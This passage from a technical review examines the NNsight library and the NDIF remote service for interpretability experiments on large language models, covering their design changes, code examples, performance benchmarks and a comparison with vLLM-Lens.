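Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues do not report how long this takes, but the amount of data is easy to estimate. In Llama 3.1 405B, the list that enters `down_proj` has 53,248 numbers per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens in 16-bit format, that is

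53,248 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 106 MB

If 16 GPUs share the layer, each already holds a sixteenth of the activations and has to receive the other 100 MB. Over a link that carries 25 GB per second, the transfer takes about 4 milliseconds. Doing this in all 126 layers takes about half a second, plus the time to coordinate the GPUs. Petals needs seconds to send one layer's activations over a home internet connection.

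The overhead depends on the size of the whole list, not on how much of it the researcher uses. Changing three numbers still means gathering all 53,248 for every token. The shards also duplicate some work, since each carries out the researcher's operations on its own full copy. Experiments on a layer's final output may avoid most of this, because the usual way of splitting a layer already leaves the complete output on every GPU.

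Memory is likely to become a problem before time does. Saving the inner activations of all 126 layers for that one text would take about 13.4 GB, on GPUs that also have to hold the model. A researcher who needs only an average or a score can use less memory by computing it inside the block and saving only the result.

### Sessions

Some experiments need many forward passes, each depending on the last. The clearest case is training, which repeatedly runs the model, measures the error and adjusts some parameters. If each pass were a separate request, the researcher would wait in the queue every time and send the adjusted parameters back to the server.

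A session avoids this by collecting several passes into one request. The server runs them in order, and a later pass can use a value from an earlier one without sending it to the laptop. The NNsight team had announced the plan in spring 2024 in a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, promising training runs that would take place entirely on the server. Version 0.3 added sessions that August.

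Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that trains a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, on Llama 3.1 70B. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, the only ones that training adjusts. In the example, the adapter consists of two narrow matrices attached to the last layer, with an inner width of 4. A layer of this model outputs 8,192 numbers per token, so the adapter has

2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 parameters

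The adapter has about a millionth as many parameters as the model, which has 70 billion. The training data are deliberately trivial, with 100 copies of a single underscore as the prompt and "Paris" as the correct next word each time. Batches of ten give ten training steps, and all ten go to NDIF as one request. The server creates the adapter, trains it and returns the finished parameters, about 262 KB in 32-bit format.

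Another listing trains a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B. A probe is a simple model trained to predict something from activations, and this one predicts the output of the second layer from the output of the first. The code goes through five words 50 times in batches of two, which takes 150 forward passes in one request.

The probe listing mistakenly gives the probe a width of 4,096, which is right for Llama 3.1 8B, but each layer of the 405B model outputs 16,384 numbers per token. The multiplication would fail as printed, and validation should catch the error before the request leaves the laptop. A probe of the correct size would have 268 million parameters and occupy about 1.07 GB in 32-bit format, so even a session can end in a large download.

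The adapter listing has a less visible problem. Before version 0.3, `.input` returned a bundle of everything that a module received, and researchers wrote `.input[0][0]` to get the activations. Since version 0.3, `.input` has returned the activations directly, but the listing still has the `[0][0]`, which now selects the first token of the first prompt in the batch. The code would therefore add the same correction to every token of every prompt. Because the sizes still match, it would run without an error, and a shape check would not catch the mistake.

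Because a session defers execution, the researcher has to specify the whole training run before it begins. If the error stops falling after ten steps, the researcher can't pause the run, look at some activations and choose a different learning rate, as they could in a notebook with a local model. Version 0.3 did let the researcher add log statements that print values during the run, so they could at least see that something had gone wrong.

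### What the graph made easy

The most practical benefit is that the same code runs locally and on NDIF, although researchers moving from a small model to a large one still have to adjust layer numbers and sizes.

Operations in the graph can also connect different inputs. NDIF demonstrates this with GPT-2 and two prompts, "Madison square garden is located in the city of New" and a row of ten underscores. The code replaces the lists of numbers that represent the underscores at the model's entrance with the lists for the first prompt's tokens. GPT-2 then continues the underscores with "York City". The researcher can also apply the model's modules out of order, for instance by sending a middle layer's activations straight to the module that scores the vocabulary, to see which words would score highest at that point.

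Version 0.3 added a way to stop a forward pass early. An experiment that reads only the sixth layer of Llama 3.1 405B doesn't need the 120 layers after it, so stopping there saves about 95% of the computation.

Other tools could build on the format too. pyvene, an intervention library from Stanford University researchers, accepts models loaded with NNsight. When pyvene's guide *NDIF Integration* was written, this worked on local models, but remote execution was still under construction.

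### What the graph made hard

Ordinary Python makes decisions as it runs, and a proxy gives it nothing to decide on. Suppose a researcher wants to change the three neurons in layer 16 only if a certain activation in layer 5 is positive:

```python
x = llama.model.layers[5].mlp.down_proj.input[0, -1, 100]
if x > 0:
    down.input[:, -1, positions] = 10
```

Python has to choose a branch as soon as it reaches the `if`, but `x` has no value until the server runs the model. Version 0.3 provided a conditional block, which stores the condition in the graph along with the operations that depend on it.

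Loops are less of a problem when their length is known in advance. The forum post from spring 2024 sets ten neurons across five layers of Llama 2 7B in one experiment, using an ordinary `for` loop over the layers. The laptop runs the loop while it builds the graph and records five separate assignments. For a training run of thousands of steps, this would produce an enormous graph, so NNsight added its own loop that stores the repeated part once. The probe listing uses a neater form of this loop, `for epoch in list(range(50))`, which looks like normal Python. An earlier line replaces Python's `list` with NNsight's version, and without that line the same loop would build a different graph.

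Debugging is harder for the same reason. A `print` inside the block shows a description of a proxy instead of the numbers. An error that depends on actual values appears only when the graph runs, after Python has moved past the line that caused it, and in a remote experiment it occurs on another machine. The researcher can save extra values and rerun the experiment, but when the service is busy, each attempt means another wait.

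This weakens the claim by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues that NNsight can express any experiment that PyTorch hooks can. A hook is an ordinary function, so it can branch on an activation's value or pass the activation to any other Python library. NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental tensor operations, which cover most of what interpretability experiments do with activations. But branches and loops that depend on values need NNsight's special blocks, and functions from outside PyTorch need extra steps to become part of the graph. Researchers could probably rewrite most experiments to fit, but they would not be writing quite the familiar PyTorch that the paper promises.

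Researchers also couldn't access every value inside a model. The graph had nodes for what entered or left a module, but none for values the module computed partway through its own code. Attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones, are an important example. pyvene's guide collects them from GPT-2 by reading the input of a module called `attn_dropout`, which works because GPT-2's code passes the weights through a separate module. The standard code for Llama does the same step inside a larger module, so this method fails there.

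Users evidently found these restrictions limiting. NDIF (2025) announced a preview of version 0.5 in July 2025, and its list of "highly-requested new features" included easier access to values inside the forward pass, the freedom to run any code in the block and easier debugging. The announcement also promised "no more proxies!" The version that followed replaced the graph with the researcher's own source code.

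## The first measurements of speed and sharing

The ICLR paper also reports how fast the first design ran. NDIF has since replaced that software, but the timings show how much time a preloaded model saves a researcher and how much of that saving is lost to network delays.

In most of the tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a dataset for indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues introduced in a 2022 study of GPT-2. An example is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The wrong answer, "John", is also in the sentence, so the gap between the two names' scores measures how strongly the model favors the correct one. For the remote comparisons, the paper gives a sample size of 128, presumably 128 repetitions of each test.

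### NNsight against other libraries

On a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, the team first compared NNsight, running without NDIF, with pyvene, Bau's earlier library baukit, and TransformerLens, a widely used tool for studying transformer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, NNsight patched the 32 sentences in 0.335 seconds, while the others took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds. On Google's Gemma 7B, all four took between 0.20 and 0.23 seconds.

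The times were less close on GPT-2 XL, the smallest model in the comparison. TransformerLens took 0.205 seconds, nearly three times as long as the 0.073 seconds that NNsight and baukit took. The paper doesn't discuss this result, but it notes that TransformerLens takes about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the parameters to a standard format.

Similar times are unsurprising because the model's own computation takes most of the time, whichever library attaches the patch. The test used a simple patch, so a graph with thousands of operations might still slow NNsight down. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own machines should choose a library for its features and ease of use. That seems right, and it means any speed advantage has to come from the service.

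### Loading once or paying on every run

For the remote tests, the team ran the same task on a dedicated machine and through NDIF, on the same kind of hardware. Most of the models belonged to OPT, a family Meta released in 2022 in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The table shows the timings in seconds and two columns calculated from them. The extra time is how much longer a run takes on NDIF. The break-even point is the number of runs at which the dedicated machine has the lower total time, including the time to load the model.

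| Model | Setup, dedicated | Setup, NDIF | One run, dedicated | One run, NDIF | Extra time per run | Break-even (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 2 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 11 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 17 |
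| OPT 30B | 11.34 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 29 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 0.85 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 0.38 | 114 |

Llama 3.1 70B shows the trade-off most clearly. The dedicated machine took 43.6 seconds to load it, while a researcher using NDIF was ready in 0.7 seconds because the server already had the model in memory. After that, the dedicated machine was faster on every run. The two totals are equal when

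43.617 + 1.992 × n = 0.695 + 2.369 × n

n = 42.922 / 0.377 ≈ 114

NDIF is therefore faster for about the first four and a half minutes of continuous work. The break-even point of 114 runs is rough because it depends on a small difference between two noisy timings. The paper gives margins of 0.117 seconds for the remote time and 0.056 seconds for the local time, but doesn't define them in the table. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 85 to 174 runs.

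Quickly checking an idea takes far fewer runs than that, and a systematic search takes many more. Searching 1,000 places in the model, with one run each, would take about 34 minutes on the dedicated machine and 39.5 minutes through NDIF. Few researchers would reserve four H100s to save five and a half minutes. Bundling the search into one session should reduce the difference, but the paper includes no session timings.

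The calculation also leaves out waiting time. Someone using a university cluster waits once, for the machine, and each minute of that wait raises the break-even point for Llama 3.1 70B by about 159 runs. On NDIF, every request joins a queue. If other people's work delayed each request by one second, the break-even point would fall from 114 runs to about 31.

The measured loading time favours the dedicated machine. Loading the model's 140 GB of parameters in 43.6 seconds requires reading about 3.2 GB per second, which suggests that they were already on fast storage nearby. A researcher who had to download them first, at 100 MB per second, would wait more than 23 minutes, though only once.

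### Two claims about the overhead

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the extra time per run as roughly constant across model sizes. This is fair for the OPT models up to 30 billion parameters, where the extra time varies between 0.29 and 0.56 seconds and does not rise with size. At 66 billion parameters it is 0.85 seconds, more than double the figure for 30 billion.

The jump for OPT 66B could come from splitting the model across GPUs. It is the only one of these OPT models too large for a single 80 GB GPU in 16-bit format, so the server may have had to gather activations from several. But Llama 3.1 70B also needs more than one GPU, and its extra time was only 0.38 seconds, less than that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The overhead doesn't rise steadily with model size in these results, but it varies too much to treat as a constant. On a similar connection, a researcher could expect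 each request to take between a third of a second and a second longer.

The paper also states that remote execution improves runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Remote execution didn't shorten the run itself at any size in the table. OPT 2.7B, the model closest to the threshold, took 0.12 seconds on the dedicated machine and 0.49 through NDIF. Remote execution saves time only if the researcher has to load the model and then runs one or a few experiments. In that case, a single run of OPT 2.7B takes 1.99 seconds in total on the dedicated machine and 0.85 on NDIF. But by that measure NDIF was also faster at 1.3 billion parameters, with 1.04 seconds against 1.31, so neither measure supports a threshold of 3 billion.

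On their project page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF has "minimal overhead compared to local execution" for large models. NDIF took 19% longer than local execution for Llama 3.1 70B and 45% longer for OPT 66B. Both delays are short enough that a person would barely notice them, but they matter more to a program that sends thousands of short requests.

These comparisons assume that the researcher has the dedicated machine. Someone with only a laptop can't run Llama 3.1 70B at a useful speed, let alone in 1.99 seconds, so the remote time of 2.37 seconds is a large improvement. For that person, the timings show that an ordinary patching experiment isn't unbearably slow when run remotely.

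### Petals and the cost of moving activations

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, which keeps researchers' custom code on their own computers. They installed private copies of both systems on a server with one Nvidia A6000 GPU and connected to it over a network carrying about 60 MB per second.

The two systems took similar times to run inference without interventions. Both returned the activations from the end of the model. NDIF could have returned only the predicted token, which is smaller, but the team had it return the activations to keep the comparison fair.

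NDIF was much faster than Petals at activation patching. Petals had to send one layer's activations to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF changed them on the server and returned only the difference between the two names' scores for each sentence. The paper shows the times only in a plot, and its description of the test doesn't name the model, so it is hard to use the result to estimate the speedup in other experiments.

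The amount of data explains the direction of the result. Suppose the model is Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and each of the 32 sentences is 15 tokens long. One layer's activations then take up

32 × 15 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.9 MB

Sending them to the researcher and back takes about 0.13 seconds at 60 MB per second, plus any connection delay. The 32 score differences that NDIF returns would fit in 64 bytes.

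The network set-up favoured Petals. The whole model was on one server, so activations did not have to pass between volunteers' machines, and the connection was about 19 times as fast as the 25 megabits per second that Borzunov and colleagues recommend for users. Petals would probably have fallen further behind over an ordinary home connection with the model spread across many machines.

NDIF loses this advantage when the researcher wants the activations themselves. Suppose someone wants to store the output of every layer of Llama 3.1 405B for a collection of texts with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. With 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token at each, the download would be

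126 × 16,384 × 100,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 413 GB

Downloading the activations from all 126 layers takes nearly two hours at 60 MB per second. Saving only one layer reduces the download to 3.3 GB and the time to about 55 seconds. If the researcher needs only the average activations at each layer, the server can calculate them and return 4.1 MB, which downloads in less than a tenth of a second.

Remote execution works best when users have little data to download. Activation patching is close to the ideal case, since its result can be a single number per sentence, while building a large local dataset of activations is close to the worst. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) lists slow downloads of activation data among the limitations of a European trial of the NDIF software.

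### One hundred simulated users

In a separate test, the team measured how response times change when many people use the same copy of a model. They loaded Llama 3.1 8B onto one Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPU with 48 GB of memory and simulated between 1 and 100 users, each as a separate process. Every request contained the word "hello" repeated up to 24 times and saved the output of one randomly chosen layer. The team recorded response times for 30 seconds at each number of users.

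The median response time rose approximately in line with the number of users, and the times also became more variable. This is what a queue should produce. At the time, NDIF had only sequential co-tenancy, in which users share the loaded model but their requests run one after another. If each request occupies the model for s seconds, and each of N users waits for a result before sending another request, then

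response time ≈ N × s

If s were 0.1 seconds, an illustrative figure, ten users would each wait about one second, and 100 users would each wait about ten seconds. The GPU completes the same number of requests per second in both cases, so each user's share shrinks as users are added.

The result is good evidence that sharing saves memory, because one GPU served 100 users who would otherwise have needed 100 copies of the model. It is weaker evidence that the service can grow, because the linear increase in response times means the server did not become more efficient with more requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to add parallel co-tenancy, which would process several users' inputs in one forward pass. GPUs usually process a batch of short inputs much faster than the same inputs one by one, so response times should then rise more slowly.

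The simulated users were more demanding than real ones in some ways and less demanding in others. They sent requests continuously, whereas a researcher may spend several minutes reading a result before sending another request. If 100 researchers each sent one such request per minute, and each request took 0.1 seconds, the GPU would be busy for only ten seconds of every minute and most researchers would hardly wait.

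But each simulated request was tiny, and a real one can contain a long text, a backward pass or a whole training run. A search with 1,000 patching runs on Llama 3.1 8B would take about five and a half minutes at the 0.33 seconds per run measured on the dedicated machine. If a researcher sent it as one session, everyone behind it in a sequential queue would have to wait for it to finish, even someone who wanted a single number. Waiting times may therefore depend more on a few large jobs than on the number of users.

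### Larger models, longer answers and failures

The timings do not include Llama 3.1 405B, the model for which a shared service should matter most. Its parameters need 810 GB of GPU memory, and the machine in the dedicated tests had about 320 GB. Loading them at the speed measured for Llama 3.1 70B would take a little over four minutes, which suggests that skipping this step would save users a lot of time. The time per run is much harder to predict, because the irregular results for OPT 66B and Llama 3.1 70B are a poor basis for estimating how much time coordinating many GPUs would add.

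The tests also left out long generations. Patching experiments need only the scores for the next token, but a model has to run 500 times to write a 500-token answer. For such an answer, the fixed delay of contacting NDIF would be a smaller part of the total time, so remote execution might compare better with a dedicated machine than it did in the patching test. Sharing would probably work less well, since one answer would occupy the model for hundreds of forward passes while other requests waited.

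The team also did not measure waiting times on the public service, which depend on what other researchers are running. *vLLM-Lens*, the 2026 announcement of an interpretability tool built on the fast model-serving engine vLLM, compares the tool's speed with NNsight's but leaves out NNsight's remote execution, so it does not report these waiting times either.

The paper also gives no count of errors in the load test, and its printed code records the elapsed time of each request whether or not it succeeded. A request that failed quickly would therefore have made the service look faster. A thirty-second test is also too short to reveal problems that build up over hours, such as memory leaks. Heithoff and colleagues ran their installation for about six weeks and saw models freeze intermittently, although most requests succeeded. A researcher halfway through a long session would lose far more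 time to one such freeze than to the extra fraction of a second on each run.

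## 2025 to 2026: the design that sends source code, and faster model servers

Since version 0.5, NNsight has run the researcher's code as written, as ordinary Python alongside the model, instead of turning the experiment into an intervention graph. A laptop now sends source code to NDIF. The change removed most of the first design's restrictions but introduced some new errors.

### A thread that waits for the model

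Suppose a researcher wants the outputs of two layers of GPT-2:

```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    early = model.transformer.h[2].output.save()
    late = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
```

When Python reaches the `with` line, NNsight reads the source code of the indented block, stops Python from running it immediately and compiles it into a function. The function runs in a worker thread, a second line of execution in the same program, and the main thread runs the model. According to NNsight's guide to version 0.5 and later, the two threads take turns, so they can't both change a value at the same time.

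The worker starts on the first line of the block and stops at `h[2].output`, because that value doesn't exist yet. The main thread runs the model as far as layer 2, where a hook passes the output to the worker. The main thread then waits while the worker saves the value, moves to the next line and stops again at `h[5].output`. The main thread resumes and runs layers 3, 4 and 5. Once the worker has the second value, it reaches the end of the block, and the main thread finishes the forward pass.

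The same experiment fails if the two lines are in the opposite order. The worker first waits for layer 5, so the main thread runs through layer 2 without stopping. By the time the worker requests layer 2's output, that output is gone, and the forward pass can't go back to produce it again. NNsight then raises an `OutOfOrderError` or, in the worst case the guide describes, the program hangs because the worker keeps waiting for layer 2.

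The intervention graph did not have this problem, because NNsight received the whole experiment before the model started. Now the software receives the researcher's instructions one line at a time.

The usual fix is to swap the lines. If that is awkward, the researcher can put one of them in a separate invoke, a block within the experiment with its own worker thread. The two workers can then wait for different layers, and each gets its value when the model reaches that layer. An invoke normally has its own prompt, but one without a prompt works on the prompts of the other invokes. A comment in the guide describes the extra invoke as a new forward pass, but according to the guide's explanation of batching, all invokes share one pass, so the extra invoke would add little computation.

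### Patching between two invokes

Invokes are also a convenient way to write activation patching, with one for the sentence that supplies the activation and another for the sentence that receives it. But both workers then need the same layer, and the second may try to use the copied value before the first has obtained it. Python reports that the variable doesn't exist. The researcher has to add a barrier, a point where each worker stops until the other has arrived:

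```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)

    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        clean = model.transformer.h[5].output[0][:, -1, :]
        barrier()

    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        model.transformer.h[5].output[0][:, -1, :] = clean
        patched = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

This rule is easy to miss, and the guide is inconsistent about it. One listing uses no barrier when it copies the Eiffel Tower prompt's values at the model's entrance into a second prompt, and it includes a comment that this works. Another listing makes the same copy with a barrier and includes a note that the code would fail without one.

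### Gradients in reverse order

A backward pass goes through the layers from last to first, so the researcher has to request gradients in that order too:

```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    early = model.transformer.h[2].output
    late = model.transformer.h[5].output
    early.requires_grad_(True)
    score = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].max()

    with score.backward():
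        late_grad = late.grad.save()
        early_grad = early.grad.save()
```

The forward part gets layer 2 before layer 5, and the backward part gets layer 5's gradient before layer 2's. Calling `requires_grad_` makes PyTorch track how later values depend on `early`.

The inner block is a separate run with its own hooks. It gives access only to gradients, so the researcher must collect all the activations before the block begins. Older attribution patching scripts no longer work if they read a gradient above the line that starts the backward pass, so their owners have to rearrange them.

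Mistakes in this part are harder to trace. An error about a layer's output includes the layer's name, but PyTorch tracks gradients by tensor, so a gradient error identifies the missing value only by a long number, such as `139820463417744.grad`.

### What ordinary Python made possible

The activations in the block are now real tensors, so ordinary Python `if` statements and loops can use their values. The ordinary `if` replaces version 0.3's special conditional block. The researcher can also call functions from other Python libraries directly.

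This also makes long remote jobs more useful. The researcher still can't pause a session to think, but the code can check the error after each step and either end the run or try a smaller learning rate when the error stops falling.

Debugging improved too. `print` shows actual numbers, and in a remote experiment NDIF sends the printed text back while the job runs. On a local model, the researcher can pause inside the block and inspect values with Python's debugger. Because the code runs as a compiled copy in another thread, NNsight rewrites its error messages to point to the original line in the researcher's file.

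Users had also asked for access to values partway through a module's code. NNsight now offers this through `.source`, which rewrites the module so that every function call inside it gets its own hook. Printing `.source` shows the module's code with a name for each call. In GPT-2's attention module, the call named `attention_interface_0` returns the result of the attention step and the attention weights. Researchers can now access the weights even when the model's code doesn't pass them through a separate module.

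But picking the right value takes care. The guide's recipe for attention weights saves the first item that `attention_interface_0` returns, while the guide's printout of the GPT-2 code shows that the weights are the second. Anyone who copied the recipe would analyse the wrong numbers without getting an error.

Running the code this way adds little time. According to the guide, setup takes about 0.3 milliseconds per experiment, and each access to an activation takes 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds. In the tests of the first design, sending an experiment to NDIF added at least 290 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times the setup time. The guide recommends reading twelve layers in one experiment rather than in twelve separate experiments, which saves about 5 milliseconds locally. With the delays from those tests, it would save more than three seconds on NDIF.

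### New ways to lose a result

Some mistakes now produce no error where they happen. For example, a researcher can run code for each token a model generates by looping over `tracer.iter[:]`. The loop has no end, so when generation stops, the worker is still waiting for another token. NNsight then issues a warning and skips everything after the loop. If one of the skipped lines was meant to save the final answer, the error appears only when a later line refers to it. Setting a limit, as in `tracer.iter[:5]`, avoids this.

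Lists cause a similar surprise on NDIF. A researcher can create an empty list outside the block and append activations to it inside when running locally, but in a remote experiment the server appends them to its own copy, and the list on the laptop stays empty. The researcher has to create the list inside the block and save it there.

These errors are easier to handle than the old restrictions because a researcher who knows the rules can follow them in normal Python. Newcomers may still find it odd that the code looks like a description of what to do with the model but depends on the model's exact execution order.

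### From bytecode to source code

The first releases of version 0.5 sent experiments to NDIF as bytecode, the compact instructions that Python produces from source code before running it, rather than as the source code itself. Bytecode changes between Python versions, so a researcher with Python 3.10 could not rely on a server with Python 3.11 to run it.

In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) submitted a large change that makes the library send source code instead of bytecode, which the server compiles with its own version of Python. Source code is much more stable across Python versions than bytecode, though a script that uses a feature new in Python 3.14 would still fail on an older server. Sending source code also means that the server runs whatever program a stranger has written, which the graph was designed to avoid.

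The same change by Fiotto-Kaufman added a function called `register`, which lets remote experiments use helper code from separate files. Researchers often keep functions in such a file, say `my_tools.py`, and import it into their experiments. When Python packs up an experiment that uses one of these functions, it normally records only the name of the file, which the server doesn't have. After the researcher calls `register` on `my_tools`, NNsight includes the contents of the file in each request.

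Another addition, `compare`, lists the versions of Python and of important packages on the laptop next to those on the server. One small change in GPT-2 shows why this is useful. In version 0.5, researchers still wrote `.output[0]` to get a GPT-2 layer's activations out of their bundle. In the introduction to version 0.8.4, NDIF notes that the layer returns the activations directly. The cause is probably a change in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that supplies the model's code. With the newer code, `.output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. A line such as

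```python
model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0
```

used to set the layer's output to zero for every prompt, and now does so only for the first one. It runs without an error in both cases. For a remote experiment, the version on the server decides which of the two happens, so a test on the laptop can give a different result from the real run.

### Jobs that run in the background

By default, a script waits at the end of the block until NDIF returns the results. With `blocking=False`, it receives a job ID and continues at once. The researcher's code can then check whether the job is queued, running or complete, and collect the saved values when it finishes. This suits a long session or a batch of independent experiments, but it doesn't make the jobs run any faster.

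NNsight's developers later refined a third mode, for programs that must stay responsive while they wait. They needed it for a web-based workbench that sends requests to NDIF for its users, and they tested it with GPT-2 on the public service.

The library can also split an experiment between the server and the researcher's computer. According to the description of Fiotto-Kaufman's change, the server can request that the researcher's computer run a particular function during the job and upload the result. This helps when a step needs data or software that exists only on that computer, but it also brings back the network delays that slowed Petals.

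### The releases in order

Version 0.5 had many small releases, and NNsight's *Releases* (2026) gives their dates and main changes. The table also includes the preview and the later versions.

| Version | Date | Main change or status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 preview | July 2025 | Ordinary Python replaces the graph |
| 0.5.8 | 10 October 2025 | A general way to collect the text a model generates |
| 0.5.13 | 19 December 2025 | Rewritten support for vLLM, including models split across GPUs |
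| 0.5.14 | 8 January 2026 | Live display of a remote job's progress; new technical documentation |
| 0.5.15 | 13 January 2026 | Simpler handling of keys and server addresses |
| 0.5.16 (development label) | January 2026 | Source code instead of bytecode; `register`; `compare` |
| 0.6.3 | Current on 20 March 2026 | Version used in the vLLM-Lens benchmark |
| 0.8.4 | 23 November 2026 | Builds for Python 3.10 to 3.14 |

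Most users probably got the changes labelled 0.5.16 in the 0.6 series, which NDIF had brought to 0.6.3 by late March. Version 0.8.4 supports five versions of Python, which is a good argument for sending source code, because with bytecode NDIF would have to match each of those versions on its servers.

Frequent releases make remote experiments harder to repeat. A published experiment may depend on the behaviour of a version that was current for only a few weeks, and researchers don't control when the server's version changes. To help others repeat a remote experiment, researchers should record the versions on both their own machine and the server, which `compare` makes easy.

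### Why ordinary model code generates text slowly

NNsight's standard mode runs models through the Transformers library, which supports a huge range of models and has code that is easy to read and modify. But Transformers is slow at generating text for many requests. The announcement of *vLLM-Lens* estimates that Transformers is about ten times slower than vLLM and less efficient with memory.

A GPU has to read all of a model's parameters from its memory each time it generates a token. OPT-30B takes 60 GB in 16-bit format. At 3 TB per second, roughly the speed of an H100, reading them takes

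60 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second = 0.02 seconds

One request would therefore get at most 50 tokens per second. If the GPU works on 64 requests at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, and the total can approach 3,200 tokens per second. Most of a model server's speed comes from keeping such batches full.

Transformers' usual method for generating text processes a fixed batch of requests until the longest answer is finished. If 31 requests in a batch of 32 need 50 tokens each and the other needs 500, the model runs 500 times. Those runs could produce 16,000 tokens, but the answers contain only 2,050, so about 87% of the capacity is wasted.

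vLLM fills the gaps. As soon as one answer is finished, another request takes its place, so the batch changes from one forward pass to the next. vLLM also saves memory. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, a model keeps some intermediate values for each of them, and vLLM sets aside memory for these in small blocks as an answer grows. More requests then fit on the GPU, and the software chooses the size of the batch itself. With Transformers, the researcher usually has to find a workable batch size by trial and error.

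For large datasets of activations, this speed can determine whether a project is possible. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own systems, gives the example of collecting activations for 3 billion tokens. This would take 347 days of continuous computation at 100 tokens per second, but about 42 hours at 20,000 tokens per second. Goodfire chose SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, because its engineers expected SGLang to need fewer code changes.

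Activation patching gains much less, because it rarely involves answers of different lengths and a fixed batch works well.

### Applying a change to the right tokens

The mixed batches that make vLLM fast also make interventions harder. In the Colosseum and Louvre experiment, each sentence had its own row, so the code could refer to row 0 and row 1. vLLM instead puts the tokens of all current requests into one long list.

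Suppose three people are using the same model. Ana has just sent a prompt of five tokens, Ben's answer is half finished and needs one more token, and Chloe has just sent a prompt of three tokens. The next forward pass has nine tokens:

| Person | Positions in this pass | Positions in the next pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 |
| Chloe | 6 to 8 | 2 |

If Ben wants to change layer 16 for his request, the software must change only position 5. One pass later, all three are generating answers and contribute one token each, so Ben's token is at position 1. Code that still changed position 5 would fail or, with more people in the batch, alter someone else's answer. vLLM can also split a long prompt across several passes, so an experiment on the prompt's last token may have to wait for the pass that contains it.

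*vLLM-Lens* is a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On every pass, it reads vLLM's record of which request is which and where each one begins, so that it can apply a change only to the intended request's slice of the data. If the model is split across several GPUs, all of them must make the change. When only reading activations, the tool takes them from one GPU, because each GPU has a complete copy of the whole-layer outputs the tool reads. It then moves the activations to the computer's ordinary memory and stores them in compressed form until the answer is complete.

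NNsight's approach is more general. According to its technical documentation, the library sends the researcher's code to the part of vLLM that runs the model. The code can act during the forward pass, on the scores for the next token, or on the token that vLLM picks. A researcher can therefore use most of the same Python as in an ordinary experiment. For example, the code can record an inner step of layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B for 30 tokens, with the model split across two GPUs.

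### The vLLM-Lens benchmark

In April 2026, the developers of vLLM-Lens compared it with other tools. Each tool ran OPT-30B on one GPU to generate 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and collected the activations of every token at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers alone, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM mode of NNsight 0.6.3 and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM was when vLLM collected no activations.

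The announcement doesn't make this comparison, but by these ratios NNsight's vLLM mode took about 31% longer than plain Transformers (10.6 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 1.31), so it lost the entire benefit of vLLM's speed in this test. The delay must have come mainly from how NNsight handled the activations, because vLLM itself was fast. The vLLM-Lens developers also attribute most of the gap to problems in NNsight that its team was already fixing, and to the smaller batches needed because those problems filled the computer's memory.

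They also tried the unfinished fix, and in this provisional test the new NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. The factor of 10.6 therefore applies to one version of NNsight, which has since reached 0.8.4. The slower result on four GPUs matters more, because people use NDIF mainly for models too large for one GPU. NNsight may be slower there because it has to allow for any experiment, including those on activations that are split across GPUs, while vLLM-Lens reads only values that every GPU already has in full.

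The developers tested their own tool on Isambard, the British computing cluster they had tuned it for, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. They used each library's default settings and looked for the largest batch that would fit in memory, which is reasonable but may not be how an expert would run each tool. They also argue that the test understates their advantage, because vLLM-Lens can apply different techniques to different requests in the same batch, and all 1,000 requests in the test were of the same kind.

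vLLM-Lens trades flexibility for speed. It works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The experiment that turns "truth" into "lie" changes three numbers within a layer, so vLLM-Lens would need an extension to run it. The *vLLM-Lens* package page says users would have to edit the tool's source code to add their own hooks, and recommends NNsight or TransformerLens for more flexibility. The residual stream is usually enough for a probe or a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's output to push the model's behaviour in some direction).

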